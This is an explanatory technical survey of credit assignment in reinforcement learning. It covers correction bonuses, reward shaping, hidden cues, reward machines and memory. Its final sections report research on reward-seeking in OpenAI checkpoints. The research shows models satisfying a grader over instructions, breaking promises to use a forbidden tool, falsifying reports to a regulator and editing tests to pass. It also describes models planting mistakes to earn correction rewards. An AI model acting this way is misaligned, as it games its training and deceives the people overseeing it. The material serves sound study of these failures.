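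The researchers also tried a discount factor of 0.8 with a multiplier of 1, which gives the first answer some credit for the second. The model again stopped revising. At these settings, a wrong first answer doesn't earn more reward than a right one unless the model is better at fixing errors than at keeping right answers. If the second answer is right either way, a wrong first answer earns more only when the multiplier exceeds 1/0.8, or 1.25.

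SCoRe can still affect first answers indirectly, because the same network writes both answers. Evidence on whether it harms first answers is mixed. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the SCoRe-trained model's first answers were less accurate than the untrained model's on seven of the eight benchmarks. They describe the second stage as maximising the sum of the rewards. If their program credited that sum to both answers, this alone could explain the drop in accuracy. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, also trained models with SCoRe and a multiplier of 10, but found that average first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma-2 9B.

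### Why a reward for progress needs a matching penalty

A reward for progress can be safe if the learner also pays for every step backwards. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, starts with a score Φ(s), called a potential, for every state s. For each move from state s to state s′, the designer adds this to the ordinary reward:

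F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding this reward doesn't change which policies are best, whatever potential the designer chooses. They also proved that if an added reward doesn't have this form, there is some environment in which it makes the learner prefer a policy that was not among the best.

The proof that the best policies stay the same rests on a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to:

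Σₜ γᵗ · (γ · Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀ · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every state between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the learner's actions can't change because it depends only on the starting state.

The discount factor in the formula keeps the learner from gaining extra reward by moving back and forth between states. Suppose a learner moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 1 and then back, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the reward were just the change in potential, the learner would gain 1 and then lose 1, discounted to 0.9, for a net gain of 0.1 per round trip. With the correct formula, it gains 0.9 and then loses 1, discounted to 0.9, for a net gain of 0.

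A learner can exploit a much larger loophole if it is rewarded for progress but not penalised for going backwards. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In early experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

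If an agent earns 1 point for every metre it moves closer to a goal and loses none for moving away, it can collect points by going in circles. When the goal is far away, a circle with a radius of 30 metres earns it about 60 points per lap. This is a *reward cycle*, a loop that a learner can repeat to gain points without making lasting progress. Deducting 1 point for every metre the agent moves away would reduce the gain per lap to zero.

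A correction bonus can have the same flaw, even though the two-attempt task is too short for a model to go round in circles. Suppose a right answer has a potential of 10, and a wrong answer or no answer has a potential of 0. Without discounting, shaping would give a reward of 10 for a right first answer and then 10 · (r₂ − r₁) for the second answer. SCoRe's bonus includes only the second reward. The table shows the total reward for both answers in each case.

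| Outcome | No bonus | Bonus for the second answer only | Bonus for both answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right-right | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Wrong-right | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Right-wrong | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| Wrong-wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both answers get the bonus, a right first answer earns 1 more than a wrong first answer followed by the same final answer, just as it does without the bonus. The theorem would also require the potential to return to zero at the end, which would remove the 10 that remains after a right final answer. Keeping that 10 makes the final answer count for more but gives no advantage to a wrong first answer.

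### Other ways to score two answers

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, warn that a model may degrade its first answer if it gets paid only for the difference between the two. With such a reward, right-right earns 0, the same as wrong-wrong. Their own method, CoCoS, gives both answers credit for one combined reward, which they designed to protect the first answer:

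R = γ · r₁ + (r₂ − r₁)

Their γ of 0.5 weights the first answer's reward rather than discounting future rewards. The formula then simplifies to r₂ − 0.5 · r₁, which gives 0.5 when both answers are right and 1 when a wrong first answer is corrected. With a 90% chance of fixing an error and a 95% chance of keeping a right answer, a wrong first answer would earn 0.90 on average and a right one only 0.45. So this reward has the flaw the researchers wanted to avoid, though in a weaker form.

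Cho and colleagues nevertheless report that their method improves first answers, likely because small models rarely revise anything. Before training, their Qwen2.5-1.5B model fixed only about 2.5% of its wrong programs when asked to check them. At that rate, a wrong first answer is worth about 0.03 and a right one about 0.49. The training is meant to make the model good at fixing its errors, and the flaw would matter only if that happened.

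When Cho and colleagues trained this model with SCoRe's first stage, the reward fell to zero. They suggest that the same repetition was the cause, because the penalty meant to constrain only the first answer also constrained the second, which was almost a copy of it.

Abbasloo and Cheng, at Microsoft Research, report that in their own code a model exploited the reward for corrections by making its first answer worse, so that there was always something to correct. They give no figures. In their method, Self-Disagreement, a model answers a question, writes an argument against its answer, judges whether the answer proposed in that argument is right, and then gives a final answer. Its first and final answers share the credit for the total reward, so a badly chosen bonus could encourage errors.

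To discourage a model from starting with a wrong answer, the training also rewards the first answer. Apart from a smaller reward for a correct ruling, a right first answer earns 1 and a right final answer earns 1. A right final answer earns 2 if both the first answer and the opposing answer were wrong, because the model then has to find the solution itself. Correcting a wrong first answer can therefore earn at most 2, the same as being right both times. Since corrections sometimes fail, a model has little to gain from starting wrong. After training, average first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B.

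Their method still had to balance correcting wrong answers against keeping right ones. They tested the models with opposing arguments from 17 sources, including the models themselves. When Qwen3-8B was right and the opposing answer was wrong, training raised the share of cases in which it ended with the right answer from 53.3% to 88.9%. When Qwen3-8B was wrong and the opposing answer was right, that share fell from 84.1% to 53.3%. Overall, its accuracy after a challenge rose by about 12 points.

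The penalties set the balance between defending right answers and accepting correct challenges. The model lost 0.5 each time it abandoned a right answer or rejected a correct challenge. When Abbasloo and Cheng raised the penalty for rejecting a correct challenge to 2 and gave every model the same arguments, the model defended right answers 5.3 points less often and accepted correct challenges 6.5 points more often.

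Another approach is to score every step on its own. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to alternate between solving a problem and checking the solution. In one version, each solution earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and each check earns 1 if it judges the solution correctly and −1 if it doesn't. A model loses points for a deliberate error and can't recover them with a later correction, because each step gets credit only for its own score.

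Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the trained models, averaged 38.2% on seven maths benchmarks with these protected step-by-step scores, and 40.3% with a simpler reward that gave the whole response 1 or −1 according to its last solution. The simpler reward gives corrections no bonus either, so it favours a planted error only if the model is more likely to end up right after making one.

### Do chat models plant mistakes?

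When a user points out an error, chat models sometimes correct it and make another error in the same reply. According to a conjecture known as *mistake seeding*, training may have taught some models to leave easy mistakes in their replies so they can earn rewards by correcting them later. This could happen only if the people or programs scoring the replies scored a good correction higher than a reply that was right from the start.

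The conjecture's author objects that training usually rewards only the last reply in a conversation, so a model gets no credit for an earlier mistake that made the correction possible. The model may learn to correct the mistakes it finds, but it has no direct incentive to make them. SCoRe's first answers are protected in the same way.

The author suggests that repeated rounds of training could get around this. Suppose developers keep only a model's high-scoring replies and use them to write the conversations for the next round. Some replies might have a style that includes small mistakes but also corrects any mistake from earlier in the conversation. In the first round, this style scores worse than a simply helpful one, but some of these replies are still kept. The next round's conversations then contain more mistakes, so the same style has more to correct and scores better. Over many rounds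 it could become common, even though no single update rewarded a mistake for making a later correction possible.

This is a hypothesis, and its author has no experiment to support it. It also requires the reward for corrections to exceed the penalty for the mistakes. The collapse that Wang and colleagues found makes one part of it more plausible, because their model apparently learned to make mistakes when both answers shared the credit for a correction. A developer who gave each conversation a single score, and scored corrections above replies that needed none, would create the same incentive without repeated rounds.

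Watching a chat model apologise and correct itself can't show whether it planted the mistake, because planted and ordinary mistakes look the same. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same conversations with the same scores, but give earlier replies credit for later corrections in only one copy. If the conjecture is right about the incentive, that copy should start making more mistakes on questions it could previously answer.

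## Feedback that depends on a cue the learner does not perceive

Suppose a learner can press a lever or leave it alone. Pressing it earns +1 when a light is on and −1 when the light is off, and leaving it alone earns 0. The light is behind a panel where the learner can't see it.

The learner gets contradictory reinforcement because it can't tell the two kinds of trial apart. Methods for tracing late rewards don't help, since the reward comes immediately and the press did cause it. The table compares the best this learner can do with what it could earn if it saw the light.

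| How often the light is on | Average reward per press | Best policy without seeing the light | Average reward per trial | Average if it saw the light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | −0.4 | Never press | 0 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0 | Any | 0 | 0.5 |
| 70% | +0.4 | Always press | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 90% | +0.8 | Always press | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If the light is on half the time, the rewards cancel out and the learner has no reason to prefer any policy. If it is on 70% of the time, the learner learns to always press and is wrong on 30% of trials.

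As with the warehouse robot that couldn't see the shelf, more data doesn't help. At 70%, it only makes the learner more certain that a press earns +0.4 on average, although no single press earns that amount.

Memory may help if the light tends to stay as it is. Suppose it switches between trials only 5% of the time. After a press that earned +1, the light has a 95% chance of still being on, so the learner should press again. After a penalty it should stop, but then it gets no more information about the light and has to try the lever now and then to find out whether the light is back on. If a coin toss decides on each trial whether the light is on, past rewards are useless too.

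### States that look alike

*State aliasing* occurs when different states of the world produce the same observation. A learner without memory chooses each action from the current observation alone. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) showed that, under state aliasing, the best policy for such a learner may have to be random.

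Their example has two states that look the same and two actions, A and B. In one state, A is correct, and in the other, B is. The correct action earns a reward R and moves the agent to the other state. The wrong action costs R and leaves the agent where it is. These are the total discounted returns when R is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9:

| Policy | Return |
| --- | --- |
| See the state and act correctly | 10 |
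| Alternate between A and B | 8 or 10, depending on the starting state |
| Choose A or B at random, half the time each | 0 on average |
| Always take the same action | −8 or −10, depending on the starting state |

An agent that always takes A is right at most once. It then gets stuck in the state where A is wrong and is penalized on every later step. An agent that acts at random keeps leaving that state. If it takes A with probability q, its long-run average reward per step is −R · (2q − 1)², which is highest when q is one half.

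Randomness gives the lever-presser no such advantage. The lever-presser's actions don't affect the light, so mixing presses with pauses only averages the results of always pressing and never pressing. A memoryless agent needs to randomise only when its own actions affect the hidden state.

Alternating is far better than acting at random, but it requires the agent to remember its last action. Random choice limits the damage from aliasing but doesn't restore the lost information. Singh and colleagues show that the gap between the best memoryless policy and the best policy for an agent that sees the state grows with R, so it can be arbitrarily large.

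Aliasing also causes problems for the usual learning algorithms. Q-learning learns a single best action for each situation, so it can't find a random policy when one is needed. With aliased states, the values it learns also depend on how the agent behaves while exploring, because that behaviour affects how often each hidden state lies behind the observation. This doesn't happen in a fully observed problem, provided the agent keeps trying everything. There may also be no fixed policy that is best for every observation. Singh and colleagues give a problem in which making one action more likely raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another.

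*Learning Policies with External Memory* credits Littman with the result that finding the best memoryless policy is computationally hard in general. The paper adds that memoryless policies often do fairly well in practice, and that sarsa(λ), an algorithm with eligibility traces, often finds good ones. These policies are appealing partly because they require little computation. In *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, Williams and Singh describe methods that use memory to estimate the hidden state as notoriously computationally demanding.

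### When even the sign of the credit is unknown

The learner pressing the lever at least learns the correct average effect of a press. But Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment in language models, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, proves that a hidden cue can leave a learner unable to tell whether an action helps or harms on average.

The proof uses a hidden coin that lands on 1 or 0 with equal probability. The text the learner sees is always the same, the action always matches the coin, and the reward is always 1. Zhang shows that two worlds could produce exactly these records. Taking action 1 instead of action 0 raises the expected reward by 1/2 in one world and lowers it by 1/2 in the other.

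The lever can illustrate this with new payoffs. An operator who can see the light presses when it is on and leaves the lever alone when it is off. A log records the operator's actions and rewards but not the light. The worlds differ only in what the other action would have earned:

| Light | Operator's action | Reward in the log | Other action in world 1 | Other action in world 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
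| On | Press | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Off | Leave alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, pressing gains 1 when the light is on and makes no difference when it is off, so its average effect is +1/2. In world 2, pressing makes no difference when the light is on and loses 1 when it is off, so its average effect is −1/2. The two worlds produce identical logs, however long the logs get, so no method that uses only the text, actions and rewards can distinguish the worlds.

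An experiment can tell the two worlds apart. If someone decides at random whether to press the lever, ignoring the light, then in world 1 pressing is always rewarded and not pressing is rewarded half the time. In world 2, not pressing is always rewarded and pressing is rewarded half the time. Zhang proposes restoring the situation just before the action, running both actions under the same conditions, and comparing their average rewards. The restored situation has to include the coin. Giving a language model the same text again doesn't restore it, because the coin was never in the text.

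A learner that chooses its own actions from what it perceives can match a hidden coin only by luck, so ordinary trial and error mostly avoids this problem. The problem arises when a model learns from the records of someone who knew more than the records show, or from a saved transcript that leaves out something that influenced the action. Zhang's proof shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

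Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) argue more generally in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that extra data, memory and computing power will not solve every decision problem. They separate questions about seeing, doing and imagining. In the lever example, a question about seeing is how often a reward followed the operator's presses, and the log shows that it always did. A question about doing is how often a reward would follow if someone pressed regardless of the light. It would always follow in world 1 and half the time in world 2. A question about imagining is whether a reward that followed a press would still have come if the operator had not pressed. It would not have come in world 1, but it would have in world 2.

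### Cues that came earlier

A learner may perceive a cue but still need it after it has gone. Suppose a worker should work until a bell rings and then stop. The bell rings once, and afterwards the workshop looks the same as before. Each step of work earns +1 before the bell and −1 after it, and resting always earns 0.

This is a *non-Markovian reward*, which depends on earlier events as well as the present state and action. A worker who can't remember whether the bell has rung is in the same position as one who can't see the hidden light. If a shift has ten steps and the bell rings during the sixth on average, a worker without memory does best by working throughout, for an average total of 2, while a worker who remembers the bell earns 6.

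A *reward machine* stores the part of the past that matters. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite set of states with a starting state, a rule for moving between states when certain events occur, and a reward rule for each state. A separate function detects the events. The machine for the bell needs two states:

| Machine state | Reward for working | Reward for resting | If the bell rings | If it doesn't |
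| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the bell | +1 | 0 | Move to "after the bell" | Stay |
| After the bell | −1 | 0 | Stay | Stay |

The reward depends on the machine's state at the start of the step, so work during the step in which the bell rings still earns +1.

The worker's program now treats the workshop's appearance and the machine state, as a pair, as the situation. It has separate action probabilities for "at the bench, before the bell" and "at the bench, after the bell". The reward depends only on the current pair and the action, so standard algorithms apply again. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that any policy has the same expected return in the paired problem as in the original.

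In the main example, an agent in an office must fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on any decorations. The grid has 108 squares and the machine has two working states, so pairing them gives 216 situations in which the agent has to learn what to do. They are paired because the right direction from a given square depends on whether the agent already has the coffee.

The agent can make up for some of this disadvantage because the program can read the reward rules directly. When the worker works for one step before the bell, the program can also calculate what the same step would have earned after the bell, and update its estimates for both situations. The +1 and the −1 then update separate estimates instead of cancelling each other.

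None of this works unless something detects the event. A machine with one state for "light on" and another for "light off" would solve the lever problem only if a sensor behind the panel sent it a signal each time the light turned on or off.

### What a finite machine cannot count

If the rule is "after the bell, rest for as many steps as you worked", the machine must store the number of steps worked. With a maximum of ten steps, it can have a separate state for each number, but with no maximum it would need infinitely many states. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that reward machines can't express rules that depend on counting visits to a state without limit. More precisely, reward machines can only distinguish histories by patterns that regular expressions can describe, which are built from sequences, alternatives and repetition.

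*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) removes this limit by adding counters that events can raise or lower. A machine with two or more counters can in principle carry out any computation, but each possible combination of counts adds a situation the learner has to learn about.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward machine a stack, a list in which it can read and remove only the latest entry. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent has to find treasure in a maze and return by the same route. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in. On the way out, the agent has to make the opposite of the latest move in the stack, and the machine then removes that move.

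With four directions and a route of up to ten moves, about 1.4 million different stacks are possible. The agent only needs the top entry, which is one of the four directions or nothing, to choose its next move, so giving the policy only that entry keeps the problem small. Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether hiding the rest of the stack loses anything, which is to solve the problem with the whole stack visible and check that situations with the same top entries have the same values and best actions.

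Most training episodes have a maximum length, so a large enough finite machine could do the counting. A counter or stack adds a compact rule that also covers longer episodes.

### Learning the machine from experience

An engineer who knows the rule can write the machine down. Otherwise, the agent has to infer it from events and rewards. In *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020), the agent acts out chosen sequences of events to find out what rewards they bring. Once it has a candidate machine, it tests the machine on further sequences and revises it if a prediction fails.

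In the treasure-hunting example, the agent earns a reward of 35 for visiting the second jeweller if it has found a map, hired a guide and fetched the treasure, but 0 if it has already sold the map to the first jeweller. The agent can discover such differences only by returning to the start many times, so the method requires a task that can be restarted. It also assumes the agent already knows how its actions move it around and needs to learn only the rewards.

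Reward machines are harder to learn when rewards depend on chance. *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an office coffee machine with a 10% chance of being faulty and making weak coffee, which earns no reward when delivered. The same events can then lead to different rewards, which an ordinary reward machine cannot represent. The paper instead uses a probabilistic reward machine, which moves between states at random, with probabilities that the agent estimates.

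In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, the long version of a 2022 conference paper, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) make the rewards random instead. In their example, an agent collects equipment, mines gold or platinum, and sells the metal at a market where prices vary. A method designed for exact rewards either finds no reward machine that fits or keeps adding states to account for random price changes. Their machine gives a range of possible rewards for each step, and the learner revises the machine only when a reward is further from the predicted average than noise could make it.

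The learner must know in advance how large the noise can be. In the lever example, if an engineer says that rewards may vary by up to 1, then +1 and −1 both fit an average of 0, and a machine with a single state explains every reward. The learner would then treat the light's effect as noise even if it could see the light. If the engineer sets the limit too low, the learner will look for cues that don't exist. Corazza and colleagues therefore assume that noise never completely hides the difference between two average rewards. With that assumption, their algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best policy eventually.

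The agent may also detect events unreliably. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the agent a probability for each machine state instead of a single state. If a sensor gives a 65% chance that the bell has just rung, the worker is 65% likely to be in the "after the bell" state. Another step of work would then earn 0.35 − 0.65, or −0.30, on average, so the worker should rest.

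The agent built by Parac and colleagues learns a reward machine while it learns the task. At the end of each episode, the program compares the probabilities the machine gave to success, failure and an unfinished episode with how the episode ended. When the average mismatch gets too large, the program learns a new machine and adopts it only if it fits the examples better than the old one. The method did about as well as agents with handwritten machines, and it outperformed an agent with a recurrent network, which had to learn what to remember. People still choose which events the sensors look for, so the agent only has to discover how those cues matter.

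### Remembering a cue and learning to look for it

An agent without a reward machine can use a neural network with memory. It must then remember the cue until it is needed and learn which earlier actions led to the reward. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) measured these easily confused abilities separately.

*Memory length* is how far back the agent must look to act or predict correctly. *Credit assignment length* is how many steps of reward must be added up before the best action has a higher total than the others. If a worker must remember a bell from 100 steps ago but is penalized immediately for working, the memory length is about 100 and the credit assignment length is 1.

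Their test was a T-maze, a long corridor with a turn at the end. A cue at one point shows whether the goal is to the left or the right, and the agent earns 1 for reaching it. There were two versions:

- In the *Passive T-Maze*, the agent starts at the cue. It gets a small penalty whenever it falls behind on its way down the corridor, so it learns quickly to keep moving. The only hard part is remembering the cue.
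- In the *Active T-Maze*, the cue is one step behind the starting point. The agent must first step away from the goal to see it, and this step pays off only at the end of the maze.

An agent that ignores the cue earns 0.5 on average in either maze. Ni and colleagues compared transformers, the networks behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older kind of network that updates a fixed-size memory at every step. In the passive maze, transformers succeeded at every length up to 1,500 steps, while LSTMs began to fail at 250 steps. In the active maze, both failed at 250 steps.

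The transformers had enough memory for the active maze, since they had remembered the same cue for six times as long, and they were reaching the end of the corridor. Ni and colleagues conclude that the obstacle was credit assignment, because the agents did not learn that the step back was worth taking. Transformers did better than LSTMs at about 100 steps, and extra layers helped only up to roughly that length. A key-and-door task gave similar results.

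The two abilities also depend on each other. Stepping back to see the cue doesn't help until the agent has learned to use it at the turn, and the agent can't learn to use the cue without seeing it. An agent that rarely happens to step back will therefore learn both slowly. Methods such as COCOA, which credit an action by its effect on the chance of a reward, help the agent learn the value of stepping back, but the agent must still be able to remember what it saw.

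Later work has mostly improved the agent's memory. *Memo* (2025) explains that transformers have an advantage in a long corridor because they can connect the final step directly to an early memory. A recurrent network has to pass the learning signal back through every step in between, and there were 10,000 of these in the paper's T-maze. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) trained agents to choose which observations to keep, and in the passive maze they quickly matched agents with an ideal memory. *Decision Titan* (2026) gave a transformer a memory that keeps learning while the agent acts. It solved a small T-maze in which the cue was just outside the five steps the network could process at once, and a standard version did not.

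Automata can also serve as memory. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) learned an automaton from recorded episodes of a T-maze where every corridor square looked the same. Both of its methods found the best policy, while an existing program for learning automata did not learn the connection between the cue and the turn.

An agent sometimes has to replace a cue as well as remember it. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with a series of T-mazes, each with a new cue. The results reversed the ranking from 2023. An LSTM agent succeeded completely in most versions, while GTrXL, a transformer-based agent, failed when the task clearly required it to overwrite its memory. An old cue left in memory can be as misleading as a missing one, because the agent will turn the way that was right in the previous maze.

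Credit assignment is a problem for language-model agents that compress their past into short notes and act on those notes later. *HiMPO* (2026) points out that such an agent can fail a task because a search tool returned the wrong evidence or because the agent left a key fact out of its notes. The final reward is the same in both cases, so training on it alone can penalise good notes for a tool's mistake. In controlled tests, the paper's method reduced this misplaced blame.

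*Memory-R2* (2026) addresses a related problem. Two runs of an agent soon have different notes, so a later difference in reward may come from those notes rather than from what the agent did next. The training program therefore restarts several runs from the same notes and compares them with one another. This holds the written memory fixed, much as Zhang's remedy requires, but the runs can still differ in anything the notes leave out.

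## Feedback that depends on a cue the learner can perceive

Without the panel, the learner could see the light and press the lever only when the light is on, so the +1 and the −1 would no longer cancel.

Psychologists call this *stimulus control*. A behaviour is under stimulus control when a cue makes it more or less likely because the cue has predicted whether the behaviour would be rewarded. One example is a dog that comes to a calm voice and keeps its distance from an angry one.

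When the learner can perceive the cue, the feedback is no longer contradictory, but there are more rules the learner might pick up. Suppose a dog has only climbed on the sofa while its owner was in the room, and the owner scolded it every time. The dog could learn "never climb on the sofa" or "stay off the sofa while the owner is here", since either rule would have avoided every scolding so far.

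### Two rules that earn the same reward

The table shows what each rule predicts.

| | Dog climbs on the sofa | Dog stays off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner in the room | Scolding under both rules | No scolding under either rule |
| Owner out | Scolding under "never", none under "while the owner is here" | No scolding under either rule |

All the dog's experience is in the top row, where the rules agree, and further scoldings only add to the same cell. The rules disagree only in the bottom-left cell, which is filled when the dog climbs on the sofa while the owner is out and somebody scolds it then, perhaps through a camera with a speaker. The dog also needs some experience of staying off the sofa while the owner is out, to compare with the scolding.

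A dog that has learned the narrower rule, to stay off the sofa only when the owner is home, will fill the missing cell by climbing up as soon as the owner leaves. If it is then scolded, it can correct its mistake. A dog that has learned never to use the sofa won't try it in the empty house, so it won't find out if the owner doesn't mind. Trial and error therefore corrects a prohibition that is too narrow more easily than one that is too broad, but only if the dog gets feedback on what it does while the owner is away. Without a camera, the owner can't give that feedback, and the comfort of the sofa strengthens the wrong rule.

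When the rewards fit both rules, the result depends on how the learner is built. Suppose a policy-gradient learner climbs with this probability:

P(climb) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c · x))

Here b is a general preference for climbing, c is a preference that counts only when the owner is present, and x is 1 if the owner is present and 0 otherwise. Both preferences start at zero, so the learner initially climbs half the time. If the owner is always present during training, every update changes b and c by the same amount. Once b + c has fallen to −4, the learner climbs only 1.8% of the time. But b is −2, so the probability rises to 12% when the owner goes out, which means the learner has learned a mixture of the two rules.

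A more conspicuous cue accounts for a larger share of the learning. If the owner's presence enters the formula as 3 instead of 1, training to the same 1.8% climbing rate leaves b at −0.4, and the learner climbs 40% of the time when it is alone. Scolding it while the owner is out would change only b, the parameter that has to fall for the learner to follow the general rule.

### The coin at the end of the level

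The best-known example of this problem comes from a video game. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both strategies took the agent along the same path and earned the same reward. Running right would have earned nothing in a level with the coin somewhere else, but training included no such levels. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses this example to introduce models that produce the right output for the wrong reason.

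*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this kind of ambiguity. In the paper, a reward function is a vector of weights, one for each feature of a situation. Each piece of feedback rules out the vectors that contradict it. For example, a preference for one run over another rules out the vectors that would rank those two runs the other way. The ambiguity is the volume of the set of remaining vectors with length at most 1.

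In the coin game, let c be the weight on collecting the coin and e the weight on reaching the right end. The possible pairs form a disc. In the original levels, a trainer prefers a run that reaches the end and gets the coin to a run that does neither, so c + e must be at least 0. This leaves half the disc, and more preferences of the same kind don't narrow it further. In a level with the coin on the left, the trainer prefers getting the coin to reaching the right end, so c must be at least as large as e, which leaves a quarter of the disc. This second condition rules out a pure "run right" reward, with c at 0 and e at 1, which the first condition allowed.

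Larian and colleagues prove more generally that if another environment allows comparisons between features that the first one doesn't, even unlimited feedback in the first cannot rule out some wrong reward functions. The remedy is to teach in several environments.

The kind of feedback also affects how much ambiguity remains. In the example with five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the least, because showing the best route implies that it beats every alternative from the same starting point. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left less ambiguity than demonstrations, because a person can compare any two runs, including runs that start in different places. Emergency stops left the most in both cases, because each one compares a run only with a shortened version of itself.

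They also wrote a program that first chooses environments that complement one another and then chooses the feedback to give in each. They tried it on 50 small grid worlds with the same reward function but different layouts, holding back 10 for testing. Agents taught this way made the best possible choices in the unseen worlds, while agents taught with the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did substantially worse. The program needs a teacher who already knows the correct reward function, so it can help the teacher teach a known rule efficiently but can't help decide which rule to teach.

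### A rule that fits every graded task

A designer can rule out "run right" by moving the coin. "Do whatever the grader rewards" is harder to rule out because it earns full reward in every training task, however varied the tasks are. The *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developers' intentions. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to make the grader reward something other than what the developers intend.

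After seeing hints of reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3, the researchers studied *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during a run of reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. However, the researchers picked this transcript for its clarity, and a model can also act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down.

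Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is a poor test because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model sided with users, reasoning that graders would reward this. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. For each claim they wanted the models to believe, they had a language model write about 4,600 articles, memos, textbooks and transcripts as though the claim were true, then trained the checkpoints on them. The documents described only what somebody preferred and never showed an AI acting on that preference, so a model could not just copy the behaviour.

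A single new belief was not enough. In early trials, the researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents about a fictional European law that required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style. A model told only about its grader might likewise infer that users wanted the same thing. So each model learned two opposed preferences at once. In one copy, the grader preferred one style and users preferred the alternative, and in another copy these preferences were reversed. The measure is:

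grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the other party prefers it

If one copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the other in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero. When averaging over several styles, the researchers used log-odds instead of percentages so that changes in styles that were already very common or very rare would still show up.

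### How siding with the grader changed during training

The experiment covered four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. European law was a control that should matter little to a program writing code. The experiment used three choices of coding style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers trained 36 models from each of four checkpoints, one model for each combination of six pairs of parties, three styles and two directions. They tested the models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

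On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but uneven on two of the other main tests. Højmark and colleagues found that neither better absorption of the documents nor more frequent recall of them due to longer reasoning explained the increase.

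They then applied the method to honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped these two preferences. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, out of roughly 300 attempts per condition.

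| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task made little difference to the late checkpoint, which had broken its promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty lowered the rate to 9%. The leadership's demand for honesty had no comparable effect when the model believed the grader rewards finishing. On a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, the gap between the two beliefs' effects was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

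To check the method, the researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, possibly because the original model already did. The researchers also tested models whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had led them to cheat by editing the tests that checked their code. The average gap rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 for another model, Kimi K2.5.

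The main result comes from a single training run of one family of models, and mostly from short tasks. The size of any one gap may depend on how convincing the documents about each party were. This matters less for the rise between checkpoints, because every checkpoint got the same documents.

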